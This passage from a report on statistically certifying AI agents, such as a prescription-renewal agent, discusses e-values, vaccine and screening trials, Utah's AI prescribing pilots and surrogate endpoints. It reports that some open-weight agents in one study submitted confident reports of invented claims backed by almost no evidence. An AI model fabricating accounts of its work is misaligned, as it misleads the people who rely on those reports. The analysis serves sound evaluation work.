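
A newer approach keeps Wald's likelihood ratio but doesn't require the tester to choose a stopping rule in advance. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) explain it as gambling in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*. A bettor starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that the agent's failure rate is at or above the limit. If the claim is true, the bettor can't expect to gain, because the odds are fair when the failure rate is exactly at the limit and unfavourable when it is higher. A large gain is therefore evidence that the claim is false.

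The bettor's final wealth is an e-value, a number that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 if the claim is true. The running total is an e-process. If M_t is the bettor's wealth after t renewals, Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939, states that if the claim is true,

P(M_t ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α

For α = 0.05, this means the bettor has at most a 5% chance of ever having 20 times the starting money, however long the betting lasts. If a bettor who starts with 1 and stops on reaching 20 got there more than 5% of the time, their average wealth would be more than 20 × 0.05 = 1, which is impossible when the bets have no expected gain. A tester who passes the agent when M_t reaches 20 can therefore check the results after every renewal and stop for any reason, including running out of money.

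The same idea gives a confidence sequence, a series of confidence intervals computed one after each observation. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate at one planned sample size, whereas with a 95% confidence sequence there is at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true rate.

The likelihood ratio is the bet that makes wealth grow fastest if the agent has the expected failure rate. A wrong guess about that rate slows the test but doesn't make false certification more likely. In simulations by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the average number of tasks needed to certify a good system ranged from 15 with a well-chosen bet to 404 with a poor one, while false certifications stayed below 5% throughout.

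Bhardwaj and colleagues also point out that the method doesn't require independent results, but it does require that an unsafe agent's chance of failing the next task be at least the allowed limit, whatever the earlier results. They give the example of a system that is equally likely to always succeed or always fail. A test meant to exclude success rates of 50% or less would certify it half the time. Repeated runs of the same patient cases cause the same problem, so tests that use e-values still need fresh, randomly drawn requests.

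Bayesian testers handle peeking differently, on the principle that a Bayesian conclusion depends only on the prior and the data, not on why the tester stopped. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) relies on this principle in proposing stopping rules for evaluating language models. It warns that the rules can go wrong if the model changes during the test or if earlier answers determine which questions come next. Ramdas and colleagues accept the principle for a prior that expresses real beliefs, but warn of problems with the default priors that many people use. A regulator who wants a 5% limit on false certification would still have to check separately that the test meets it.

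### A sequential test of the renewal agent

Suppose the regulator wants to exclude a rate of 2 severe failures per 10,000 renewals, twice the clinicians' rate, and the company expects its agent to have a rate of 0.5. Each clean renewal multiplies the bettor's wealth by

(1 − 0.00005) / (1 − 0.0002) ≈ 1.00015

Wealth reaches 20 after ln(20) / 0.00015, or about 19,970, clean renewals. A severe failure multiplies wealth by 0.00005 / 0.0002, or one quarter, and the agent then needs ln(4) / 0.00015, or about 9,240, more clean renewals to recover.

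A fixed test that permits no failures needs only 14,980 renewals to exclude the same failure rate. It amounts to betting all of one's wealth on each renewal being clean. The wealth grows faster than in the sequential test, but the first failure wipes it out, a mistake that Ramdas and colleagues call "betting the farm". An agent with the expected failure rate has a 53% chance of failing at least once in 14,980 renewals. The sequential test needs 4,990 more renewals, but an agent can still pass it after a failure.

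| Severe failures so far | Renewals needed to pass the sequential test | Chance that an agent at 0.5 per 10,000 has passed by then | Renewals in a fixed test that permits this many failures | Chance of passing the fixed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19,970 | 37% | 14,980 | 47% |
| 1 | 29,210 | 60% | 23,700 | 67% |
| 2 | 38,450 | 74% | 31,500 | 79% |
| 3 | 47,690 | 83% | 38,800 | 87% |

The fixed test is better in every row, but the company has to choose one row before it starts. In the sequential test, it can move down the table as failures occur. If the company keeps testing, an agent that fails 0.5 times per 10,000 renewals will eventually pass, after about 37,000 renewals on average. An agent whose failure rate is at the limit has a 1.8% chance of passing at the first opportunity, and later opportunities raise its total chance to only 5%.

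A wrong guess about the agent's failure rate does lengthen the test. An agent exactly as safe as the clinicians, at 1 failure per 10,000, would need about 263,000 renewals on average, because its failures cancel nearly all the gains from its clean renewals. Basing the bet on a rate of 1 per 10,000 instead of 0.5 would reduce that to about 98,000, but an agent with a clean record would then need 29,960 renewals instead of 19,970. The company can also split its stake equally between the two bets, which adds at most 4,620 renewals to the 19,970 for an agent with a clean record.

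The confidence sequence allows unlimited looks at the data, but its upper bound is higher as a result. After n clean renewals, the bound is about 0.5 per 10,000 plus 3/n. For 30,000 clean renewals, that is 1.5 per 10,000, compared with 1 per 10,000 from the rule of three.

Even if the stopping rule is checked after every renewal, each renewal's result is known only once its follow-up ends. With 90 days of follow-up and 100 renewals a day, about 9,000 renewals would always be awaiting a result.

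### A vaccine trial designed around one rare harm

The drug company Merck ran the Rotavirus Efficacy and Safety Trial (REST) to test RotaTeq, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. The trial had to deal with a harm about as rare as the renewal agent's. Heyse, Kuter and colleagues (2008) describe its design in *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*.

The trial was necessary because of an earlier vaccine, Wyeth's RotaShield, which the United States licensed in 1998. RotaShield's own trials had found no clear link with intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. Within a year of the vaccine's introduction, doctors had reported 15 cases in vaccinated infants, according to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, and the authorities suspended its use. Wyeth withdrew it in October 1999. Later studies estimated that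 it caused about one extra case per 10,000 infants, and *Rotavirus Vaccines* notes that the trials before licensing had been too small to show this.

Merck randomly assigned infants to the vaccine or a placebo at more than 500 sites in 11 countries. The trial had one stopping rule for harm and another for success.

**Harm.** After each confirmed case of intussusception, an independent board compared the two groups. It could recommend stopping if the lower end of the 95% interval for the relative risk was above 1. One boundary covered the 42 days after any dose, and the other covered vaccinated infants' first 7 days after a dose, when most of the RotaShield cases had occurred. By the investigators' formula, if the placebo group had no cases, six in the vaccine group would have crossed the 42-day boundary and three would have crossed the 7-day boundary.

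Once at least 60,000 infants had completed follow-up, the trial would succeed if the upper end of the 95% interval for the relative risk over 42 days was 10 or lower. If it was higher, Merck would add infants in groups of 10,000, up to a maximum of 100,000.

The limit of 10 was less lenient than it sounds, because the investigators expected only eight cases among the first 60,000 infants if the vaccine was harmless. With eight cases, the vaccine could pass only if no more than four were in the vaccine group. In simulations, a harmless vaccine had a 94% chance of success and a 6% chance of being stopped by mistake. A vaccine that multiplied the risk by six or more was almost certain to be stopped. For a vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk, the chance of stopping was 85% or 91%, depending on which study of RotaShield the investigators used.

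The results for the first 60,000 infants did not meet the success criterion, so Merck enrolled about 10,000 more. Heyse and colleagues estimate that a trial of fixed size would have needed about 85,000. Vesikari, Matson and colleagues (2006), in *Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine*, reported the results:

| | Vaccine | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Infants monitored for serious harm | 34,035 | 34,003 |
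| Intussusception within 42 days of any dose | 6 | 5 |
| Intussusception within a year of the first dose | 12 | 15 |

The reported relative risk over 42 days was 1.6, with an interval from 0.4 to 6.4, so the vaccine passed. The raw ratio was only 1.2 (six cases against five), but the published estimate is higher because the investigators adjusted it for the stopping rules.

The final criterion alone gave weak protection. The investigators assumed a background rate at which about 1.4 per 10,000 unvaccinated infants would develop intussusception during the follow-up periods. A relative risk of 6.4 would therefore mean about 7.5 extra cases per 10,000, several times RotaShield's excess. The 7-day boundary was more useful because it covered the period when RotaShield had caused harm. A prescription-renewal company could similarly set a separate boundary for blood thinners, or for patients with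 kidney disease.

Large studies after licensing did find a small risk. *Global Experience With Rotavirus Vaccines* reports about 1 to 6 extra cases per 100,000 infants for RotaTeq and a similar vaccine, Rotarix. It also notes that the trials could not have detected an increase smaller than 1 per 10,000. Health authorities kept recommending both vaccines because the benefits were much larger. REST had ruled out a risk as large as RotaShield's, but 68,000 infants were too few to show that the vaccine never caused the harm.

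The trial also depended on thorough follow-up, because with only 11 cases in total, losing track of a few sick infants could have changed the result. Staff contacted parents 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose, and completed safety follow-up for more than 99.9% of the infants. Missed failures could likewise change the result of a renewal test in which only one or two are expected.

### Different rules for harm and for success

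REST's investigators deliberately didn't correct the harm boundary for repeated looks. A correction would have reduced false alarms, but if the vaccine had been dangerous, more infants would have received it before the boundary was crossed. It makes sense to require less evidence to stop a test than to pass an agent, because a false alarm delays a good product, while a false certification can expose millions of people to a bad one.

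A harm rule also can't make false certification more likely, because it can only end the test without a pass. The same is true of a futility rule, which ends a trial that has little chance of success. Ciolino and colleagues describe a trial of intensive blood-sugar control in stroke patients, which stopped for futility after enrolling 1,151 of the planned 1,400. Such rules reduce power somewhat, because they occasionally stop a trial that would have succeeded.

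For the renewal agent, the company could use Wald's lower threshold as the harm rule and reject the agent if the bettor's wealth drops to one tenth of its starting value. That happens with two severe failures in the first 3,130 renewals, three in the first 12,370 or four in the first 21,610. If an agent averages ten severe failures per 10,000 renewals, the rule has an 82% chance of rejecting it within the first 3,130. By Ville's inequality, the rule has at most a 10% chance of ever wrongly rejecting an agent that averages the expected 0.5 per 10,000.

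The harm rule should continue after the agent passes. Bhardwaj and colleagues designed their software so that a certificate, once issued, stays valid, and they checked this by putting a certified system through 340 failures in a row. This is statistically correct, because Ville's inequality limits the chance that wealth ever reaches 20, whatever happens afterward. But a prescribing agent should be stopped after even three severe failures in a week, although its certificate remains valid.

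### Monitoring committees

Companies shouldn't apply these rules to their own products, because they have a strong interest in the result. REST used two independent bodies. A committee of experts who didn't know which infants had received the vaccine decided whether each reported case was intussusception. The monitoring board then learned whether the infant had received the vaccine, plotted the case against the stopping boundaries and recommended whether to continue the trial. The board also reviewed all the other safety data every six months.

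Ciolino and colleagues recommend that only the board and its statistician see the interim results, and that the company receive only general advice, such as whether to continue. Pocock had argued for similar secrecy because doctors who see an interesting but inconclusive difference may treat or enrol later patients differently. Secrecy also matters in an AI test because a company that sees a failure can quietly change the agent.

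Keeping results secret is harder with an agent, since the company usually runs it and can read every decision it makes. But the company doesn't need to see what happens to the patients afterwards. An independent committee could receive the hospital records directly, pass them to the outside physicians who judge severe failures, and not share the running count with the company.

Ciolino and colleagues also regard boundaries as guidelines that a board should weigh with everything else it knows. They cite a trial of the Alzheimer's drug atabecestat, which ended after 557 of a planned 1,650 people had joined. It ended because the drug was damaging livers, though its main purpose was to measure thinking and memory. A committee for the renewal agent could similarly stop the test over a leak of medical records, which the definition of severe failure doesn't cover. The committee should have much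 less freedom to pass an agent, and should never pass one that has missed the success boundary.

### Fixing a failure and testing again

When an agent fails a test, its developers naturally find the cause, fix it and continue testing. If they also delete the failure from the record but keep the failure-free runs from before the repair, no failure ever counts against the agent, so every agent will eventually pass.

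The repaired agent is a new version, so the count has to restart at zero. The company also needs fresh requests, since the developers may have fixed only the cases they saw. Restarting keeps the chance of false certification to 5% for each version, but not for the whole project. If a company tests ten versions whose failure rates are all exactly at the limit, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass.

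Alpha spending can solve this too. The company could allow a 2.5% error for the first version, 1.25% for the second and half the previous amount for each one after that, so that the total never exceeds 5%. To rule out a failure rate of 2 per 10,000, the first version would need 18,440 renewals without a failure and the second 21,910. Each later version would need about 3,470 more than the one before. This is a modest increase and allows an unlimited number of attempts, but the method works only if the company registers every attempt before starting it.

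Drug regulators similarly distinguish between planned and unplanned changes. ICH's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft international guideline, allows trials to change as results come in. According to Bretz, Rantell and Koch, in *Development of the ICH E20 guideline on adaptive designs in clinical trials*, the guideline covers only changes planned in advance. A repair after an unexpected failure is hard to plan in detail, but a company can decide beforehand that any repair restarts the count.

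### What small test budgets can show

Some developers already use Wald's test on AI agents. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a software tool of the same name that checks whether an agent has become worse after a change. The tool returns a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials with five language models on shopping, customer-support and programming tasks, at a total cost of $227.

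In AgentAssay's main comparison, Wald's test stopped after 22 runs, 78% fewer than the 100 used by a fixed test. But every agent passed every run, so the test always stopped at the same point and there was no drop in the pass rate to detect. AgentAssay also compares patterns such as the length of answers and the number of steps. These comparisons detected changes in behaviour 79% to 86% of the time, which may be a useful warning, but a change such as a longer answer isn't a severe failure.

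AgentAssay's version of Wald's test also starts by assuming that the agent is good enough. It limits the chance of failing a good agent to 5% and the chance of passing a bad one to 10%. This is reasonable for routine checks during development, but a certification test should put the stricter limit on passing a bad agent.

The number of runs matters more than either of these points. An agent that fails one run in ten has about a 10% chance of completing 22 runs without a failure, so a test this short is useful only for very unreliable agents. Many developers' tests are not much longer. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) reports that practitioners are commonly advised to use 10 to 50 cases. Even 50 cases without a failure leave an upper bound on the failure rate of about 6%, or 600 failures per 10,000 runs. If a single agent had completed all 7,605 of Bhardwaj's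 trials without a failure, on a different case each time, the bound would still have been about 4 per 10,000.

Bhardwaj's trials cost about three cents each, so 19,970 simulated renewals would cost about $600. He estimates that a complex run of a leading model costs $5 to $15, which would bring the total to between $100,000 and $300,000. A company that hopes to handle a million renewals a year could afford either amount, although neither includes paying physicians to judge the results.

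## Trials that have compared AI with human professionals

Few researchers have given AI systems and professionals the same work and counted the serious mistakes each made. The largest such trial, in Swedish breast cancer screening, shows how much data this comparison needs even when the harm is far more common than one in 10,000. Most other comparisons are much smaller, and several measure average skill instead of harm.

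### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,915 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. The control group had standard double reading, in which two radiologists check every mammogram (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*). In the other group, an AI system first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The AI-supported method reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44% (Lund University, *AI support in breast cancer screening*).

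Losing the second reader is risky because if the AI gives a visible tumour a low score and the only radiologist overlooks it, the woman is told her result is normal. The investigators therefore compared interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening and before the next one is due. Sweden invites most women to screening every 18 months to two years, so they had to wait about that long for the results.

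Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The number of cancers in the table is calculated from the rates HealthDay (2026) reported.

| | AI and one or two radiologists | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial's margin allowed a rate up to 20% higher with AI, so the AI-supported method passed narrowly. By the same calculation, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have raised the upper limit above 1.20.

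The result was also lucky, unless the AI really is better. If the two methods were equally good, a trial with this many interval cancers would have only about a one-in-four chance of meeting a 20% margin. A 90% chance would have required about 1,260 interval cancers, and so more than 700,000 women. Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group, which makes a real improvement plausible, but the trial did not establish one because the confidence interval includes 1. ecancer nevertheless reported that AI-supported screening "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years, and AusDoc's headline made the same mistake.

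The results rule out more than about 2.8 extra interval cancers per 10,000 women, which is reassuring for a harm that already affects 17 or 18 women in 10,000. The same limit would be much less reassuring for a harm as rare as the renewal agent's. If the two radiologists caused some other serious harm to one woman in 10,000, the control group would have about five cases, and the AI group would need about 15 for the difference to be statistically significant. Even a trial of 100,000 people can therefore easily miss a doubling of a harm that rare.

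Interval cancers also include tumours that nobody could have seen at the screening because they grew afterwards. These occur equally often in both groups and pull the ratio towards 1, as reviewers' false alarms would in a trial of the renewal agent. If they made up half of the control group's interval cancers, an overall increase of 18% would mean that the AI group missed 36% more visible tumours than the control group.

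In MASAI, a radiologist working with AI read every mammogram, so the result doesn't show what would happen if the AI cleared low-risk women by itself. The result also applies to only one product, version 1.7.0 of ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). AJMC (2026) adds that the trial covered one country and one round of screening, and that less experienced radiologists might get different results. Nearly five years passed between the first enrolment and the final report, so a company that replaces its model every few months would have retired the tested version long before the report came out.

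### A fixed goal for an eye test

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, an AI system that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. It was the first device the agency authorised to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe the trial behind that decision in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. The investigators gave every participant the AI test and compared its results with those of a specialist reading centre, which had more detailed images. The trial had no separate group of patients whom clinicians examined in the usual way.

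The system had to meet fixed goals of detecting at least 85% of the patients with more than mild disease and correctly clearing at least 82.5% of the others.

| | Goal | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom the system detected | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Patients without it whom the system cleared | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The estimated detection rate was above the goal of 85%, but the lower end of its interval was not, so the trial did not rule out a rate below 85%. The system would have failed on this measure under the rule for the renewal agent, which requires the whole interval to be on the right side of the limit. It met the second goal comfortably.

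A fixed goal makes a trial much smaller, because the investigators need no control group and do not have to measure how often clinicians fail. The investigators enrolled 900 people and could analyse the results of 819. Meeting the 85% goal does not show whether patients would do better with the AI or with an eye doctor, so someone has to justify the number on other grounds. There was a good argument for accepting it here, because many people with diabetes skip their regular eye examination, and the disease usually progresses slowly enough for the next test to catch what the last one missed.

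That argument doesn't apply to prescriptions. The AI missed 25 of the 198 patients who had the disease, or about one in eight. A renewal agent that missed one in eight dangerous drug interactions could put patients in hospital within weeks, and no later test would undo the harm. A company could still use the single-group design to test such an agent, with a limit of 1 severe failure per 10,000 renewals, but the trial would need tens of thousands of renewals instead of hundreds.

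### AI agents and human reverse engineers

The October 2026 study *Humans vs. Machines* tested AI agents closer to those companies now build. Nine agents analysed two small programs, RPC and Secrets, without access to the source code. Each agent made five attempts at each program and wrote a report. Graders checked the report for seven facts about how the program worked and how an attacker could break into it, and gave one point for each. The human scores came from an earlier study of 48 people. For each program, the researchers compared the agents with the ten people who had scored the most points per minute.

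| Average score out of 7 | RPC | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best humans | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 humans | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |

An agent passed if the results ruled out an average score more than one point below that of the ten best humans. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 passed on both programs, and took between a seventh and a quarter of the humans' time. The standard was demanding because the researchers picked the ten people partly for having done well on these same programs, and they would probably score a little lower on new ones.

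The results are also specific to the models and set-up tested. When the researchers averaged the scores of the three models they classed as "frontier", the group failed on RPC because Gemini's low scores outweighed the others. When they gave the small model Gemma 4 a readable version of the whole program at once, instead of letting it request pieces through a tool, its average on RPC rose from 3.2 to 7.0. As with the renewal agent, the two arrangements count as different versions and need separate tests.

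These results don't show how often the agents fail badly. An agent that gets all seven points in nine attempts out of ten, but invents its whole report in the tenth and scores zero, would average 6.3. That is 0.4 below the best humans on RPC and well within the margin. An otherwise perfect agent could invent up to 18% of its reports and still have a true average inside the margin.

The agents scored zero in 17 of the 90 main attempts. In about 12 of those, the agent made no more than two useful requests for information but still handed in a complete report full of claims it had no evidence for. All of these invented reports came from open-weight models, which anyone can download, and none came from the three agents that passed. For a company that wants to know whether a program is dangerous, a confident false report may be worse than no report, but both score zero, the lowest possible score.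 A test of severe failures would have to count the false reports separately.

There were also far too few attempts to assess rare failures. An agent that made ten attempts without inventing a report could still invent one as often as 26% of the time. That figure assumes the attempts were independent, but the researchers had set the models to vary as little as possible between attempts, and there were only two programs. If each program counts as one trial, the upper bound is 78%.

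Grading would become a problem in a larger test. The researchers used another AI model, GPT-5.1, to mark the reports, and it agreed with human experts on 94.5% of the 200 answers they checked. That is good enough for comparing averages, but grading mistakes at that rate would far outnumber severe failures that happen once in 10,000.

### Clinical conversations and clinic visits

Two studies from 2025 tested AI in medical work that is closer to prescribing. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu et al.) compared Google's system AMIE with 20 primary care doctors. Across 159 scenarios, actors playing patients texted with AMIE and with a doctor in random order, without knowing which was which. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, including diagnostic accuracy.

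Using actors as patients means the AI can't hurt anyone, but it also fixes what the patient knows and is willing to say, which leaves out one of the most common sources of danger in real prescribing. Doctors do not usually work by text chat, so the format probably favoured the AI. If none of the 159 conversations had contained a dangerous recommendation, the upper bound on the rate of such recommendations would be about 1 in 53.

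*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues) covers 39,849 real visits to clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had an AI tool that checked their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Outside physicians rated 5,666 of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool than in the group without it. This is better evidence about practice than the conversations with actors, but the clinician still made every decision, and most of the errors were ordinary. If about half of the rated visits were in the AI group, a severe failure that appeared in none of them could still occur in up to about 1 visit in 940.

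However, the study suggests a way to run the renewal trial. The company could collect tens of thousands of cases in ordinary practice and pay outside physicians to review a random sample for common mistakes. It would have to follow every patient to find severe failures, because a sample would miss most of them.

### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah's pilots have no control group, but the state compares each AI system's decisions with those of physicians to decide how much independence to give it. Doctronic's pilot is the best documented. The state has since approved similar pilots by Legion, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, and Nolla Health, whose AI examines photographs of people with acne and prescribes a treatment. TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) gives the figures for Nolla.

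| Pilot | Physicians check before the pharmacy gets the prescription | Physicians check afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | A random sample each month |
| Nolla | First 100 prescriptions | Next 400 patients | At least 10% a month |

Accounts differ on the size of Doctronic's first phase. The signed agreement covers 250 patients in all, while Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The difference matters most for the riskiest drugs. If 5% of 250 patients take blood thinners, physicians will check only about 12 of them, and finding no failures in 12 patients would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 22%. With 250 prescriptions for blood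 thinners, the bound would be 1.2%. The agreement lists nine classes of drug, so reviewing 250 prescriptions in each would take 2,250, which is still a small test.

After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase, although The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board had asked for the pilot to be suspended immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a physician was reviewing every renewal. It said the company must demonstrate "consistent safety" before the second phase, but did not define that in numbers.

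The refusal was reasonable for current patients. Physicians' checks also produce useful evidence, because every disagreement shows what the AI would have done without them. Doctronic analysed the disagreements using a published scale of medical risk. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that none of the cases the company had reported was rated above "minor-to-moderate". But the state has published its results as percentages without the number of cases, so outsiders cannot calculate an upper bound.

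Reviewers can't catch every dangerous renewal. Fierce Healthcare reported that they judged whether each one was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient didn't mention a new diagnosis of kidney disease, the AI and the physician would both miss it and agree with each other. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy listed kidney disease, pregnancy and recent hospital stays among the facts that a full medical record may contain but the pharmacy records Doctronic consults may not. To find such failures, the state would have to obtain the patients' hospital records or compare the AI's decisions with those of a clinician who has the full record.

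Unlike Doctronic's agreement, Legion's sets pass marks. The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion's AI to make decisions that physicians agree with on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. This allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. These pass marks are a clear improvement on having none, but they are both too strict and too lenient.

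The agreement required to pass the first stage of Legion's pilot is too strict because physicians often disagree with one another. The State of Utah's slide presentation *Healthcare AI* reports that physicians in Doctronic's pilot agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. If agreement on psychiatric renewals were 97%, Legion's system would have a 13% chance of passing the first stage. At 91%, the first reviewer's rate in Doctronic's pilot, it would have almost no chance. A second physician in the AI's place would do no better. Companies may respond by making the AI hand over every difficult case, which raises agreement without making the AI any better at the cases it keeps.

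The required agreement rate is too lenient because it counts all disagreements equally. Nine disagreements in 1,000 requests would be acceptable if they were all about whether to order a blood test. But if all nine would have put the patient in hospital, the system would be failing 90 times as often as the clinicians in the renewal example and would still pass. The state should keep the agreement rate as a check on ordinary quality and set it near the rate at which physicians agree with each other. It should also add a separate rule that a single severe failure stops the pilot.

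The later monthly checks do little to find rare failures, because if the AI makes one severe error in a month, a 10% sample has a one-in-ten chance of including it. At that stage, the state depends mainly on complaints and on harm the company learns of. In October 2026, the state announced outside evaluators along with its new pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). These evaluators could help most by examining cases in which someone was later admitted to hospital, whether or not the monthly sample included them.

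Doctronic's second phase would suit a longer test because the AI acts first and physicians check every decision soon afterwards. Extending it from 1,000 patients to 30,000 renewals would provide enough cases to test a limit of 1 in 10,000. Nolla's pilot needs far fewer cases because it covers only eight treatments that patients apply to the skin, and the company's chief executive says their side effects are limited to local irritation or dryness. Restricting the pilot to these mild treatments protects patients in a way that reviewing 500 prescriptions could not.

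### Failure rates that the studies could exclude

The next table gives the upper bound on the rate of a severe failure if none occurred in the AI group, calculated with the rule of three or, for very small samples, the exact formula. The bounds assume that cases are independent and that reviewers would have noticed the failure. For the Utah pilots, the table gives the bound that would apply if the planned reviews finished without a severe failure. Only MASAI is large enough to exclude a rate of 1 in 10,000, and only for the AI and radiologists working together.

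| Study | Compared with | Cases in the AI group | Upper bound after a clean record, per 10,000 | What the main result ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Two radiologists | 53,043 women | 0.6 | Interval cancers more than 18% above the radiologists' rate |
| Nairobi clinics | Clinicians without the tool | About 2,800 rated visits | 11 | No limit on severe failures |
| Doctronic, both full-review phases | Reviewing physicians | 1,250 patients | 24 | Nothing yet, as the state has published no counts |
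| Legion, both full-review phases | Reviewing physicians | 1,250 requests | 24 | Nothing yet |
| IDx-DR | Fixed goals | 819 patients | 37 | Missing more than 18.2% of patients with the disease |
| Nolla, both full-review phases | Reviewing physicians | About 500 prescriptions | 60 | Nothing yet |
| AMIE | Primary care doctors | 159 conversations | 190 | No limit on severe failures |
| *Humans vs. Machines* | Ten best of 48 people | 10 attempts per agent | 2,600 | For three agents, an average more than one point below the best humans' |

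## Surrogate endpoints that occur more often than the failure itself

Testers can learn more from a small trial by measuring a surrogate endpoint in place of the severe failure. A surrogate endpoint is an event that happens more often or earlier than the failure. For an AI agent, it could be a near miss, a broken rule, a human takeover or a minor mistake.

Suppose clinicians break a prescribing rule in 1 of every 100 renewals, for example by renewing a drug without a recent kidney test. That is 100 times as often as they put someone in hospital. A comparison with a ratio margin of 1.5 still needs about 128 events in each arm, but testers would need only 12,800 renewals per arm to collect them, instead of 1.28 million. At 100 renewals a day in each arm, that would take about four months instead of 35 years. The testers would also avoid the 90-day wait, because they can see a broken rule as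 soon as the agent makes its decision.

However, the result would be about broken rules. It would support a claim about hospital admissions only if broken rules and admissions are linked in the same way for the agent as for the clinicians.

### When a surrogate can replace the outcome

The statistician Ross Prentice set a strict standard in 1989. Under Prentice's criterion, the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the true outcome. Once a researcher knows what happened to the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received adds nothing. For the renewal agent, this means

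P(severe failure | rule broken or not, agent) = P(severe failure | rule broken or not, clinician)

*Informed decision‐making* explains that Prentice wanted a valid test for a difference in the surrogate to also be a valid test for a difference in the true outcome. The table shows two ways an agent could break half as many rules as clinicians and still do more harm. Rates are per 10,000 renewals.

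| | Broken rules | Share of broken rules that cause a severe failure | Severe failures with no broken rule | All severe failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 100 | 1% | 0 | 1 |
| Agent that breaks the same kinds of rule | 50 | 1% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Agent that breaks more dangerous rules | 50 | 5% | 0 | 2.5 |
| Agent that also fails in new ways | 50 | 1% | 2 | 2.5 |

Only the first agent meets Prentice's criterion. To distinguish it from the second agent, testers would have to compare how often a broken rule leads to harm in each arm. Showing that this share is less than 1.5 times as high in the agent's arm as in the other would require about 256 severe failures, and the surrogate was meant to avoid the need to observe that many. Drug researchers have the same problem. According to *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, a single trial usually has too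 little power to check the criterion, so statisticians began combining many trials.

With data from many trials, researchers can use a weaker, trial-level standard. They plot each treatment's effect on the surrogate against its effect on the true outcome and see how well the first predicts the second. Blood pressure does well by this standard. In *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) cite an analysis of 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants, in which larger falls in blood pressure went with proportionally larger falls in strokes, heart failure and deaths. Because the benefits differed between classes of drug, Manyara and colleagues recommend gathering further evidence before using blood pressure to judge a surgical treatment.

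Many surrogates do worse. Manyara and colleagues also cite a review of cancer trials in which 52% of the surrogates had a correlation of 0.7 or less with the effect on survival, and only 23% had one of 0.85 or more. A correlation of 0.7 means that the effect on the surrogate explains about half of the variation in the effect on survival.

Even if patients with worse surrogate values tend to have worse outcomes in every hospital, that correlation may provide little evidence about how outcomes will change when a treatment changes the surrogate.

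### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Heart attack survivors who often have extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress these beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing them saves lives.

The investigators recruited patients who had at least six such beats an hour and few or no symptoms. They first gave each patient up to three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) to find one that suppressed the extra beats. According to *Preliminary report* (1989), they found one for 1,727 of 2,309 patients (75%). Only these patients entered the main trial, where the investigators randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. Every patient in the drug group had therefore already done well on the surrogate.

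The investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide in April 1989, after 56 of 730 patients on the two drugs and 22 of 725 on placebo had died. The risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs as on placebo, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 4.5. The table shows the final totals by cause after an average of 10 months, as reported in the medical digest Journal Watch.

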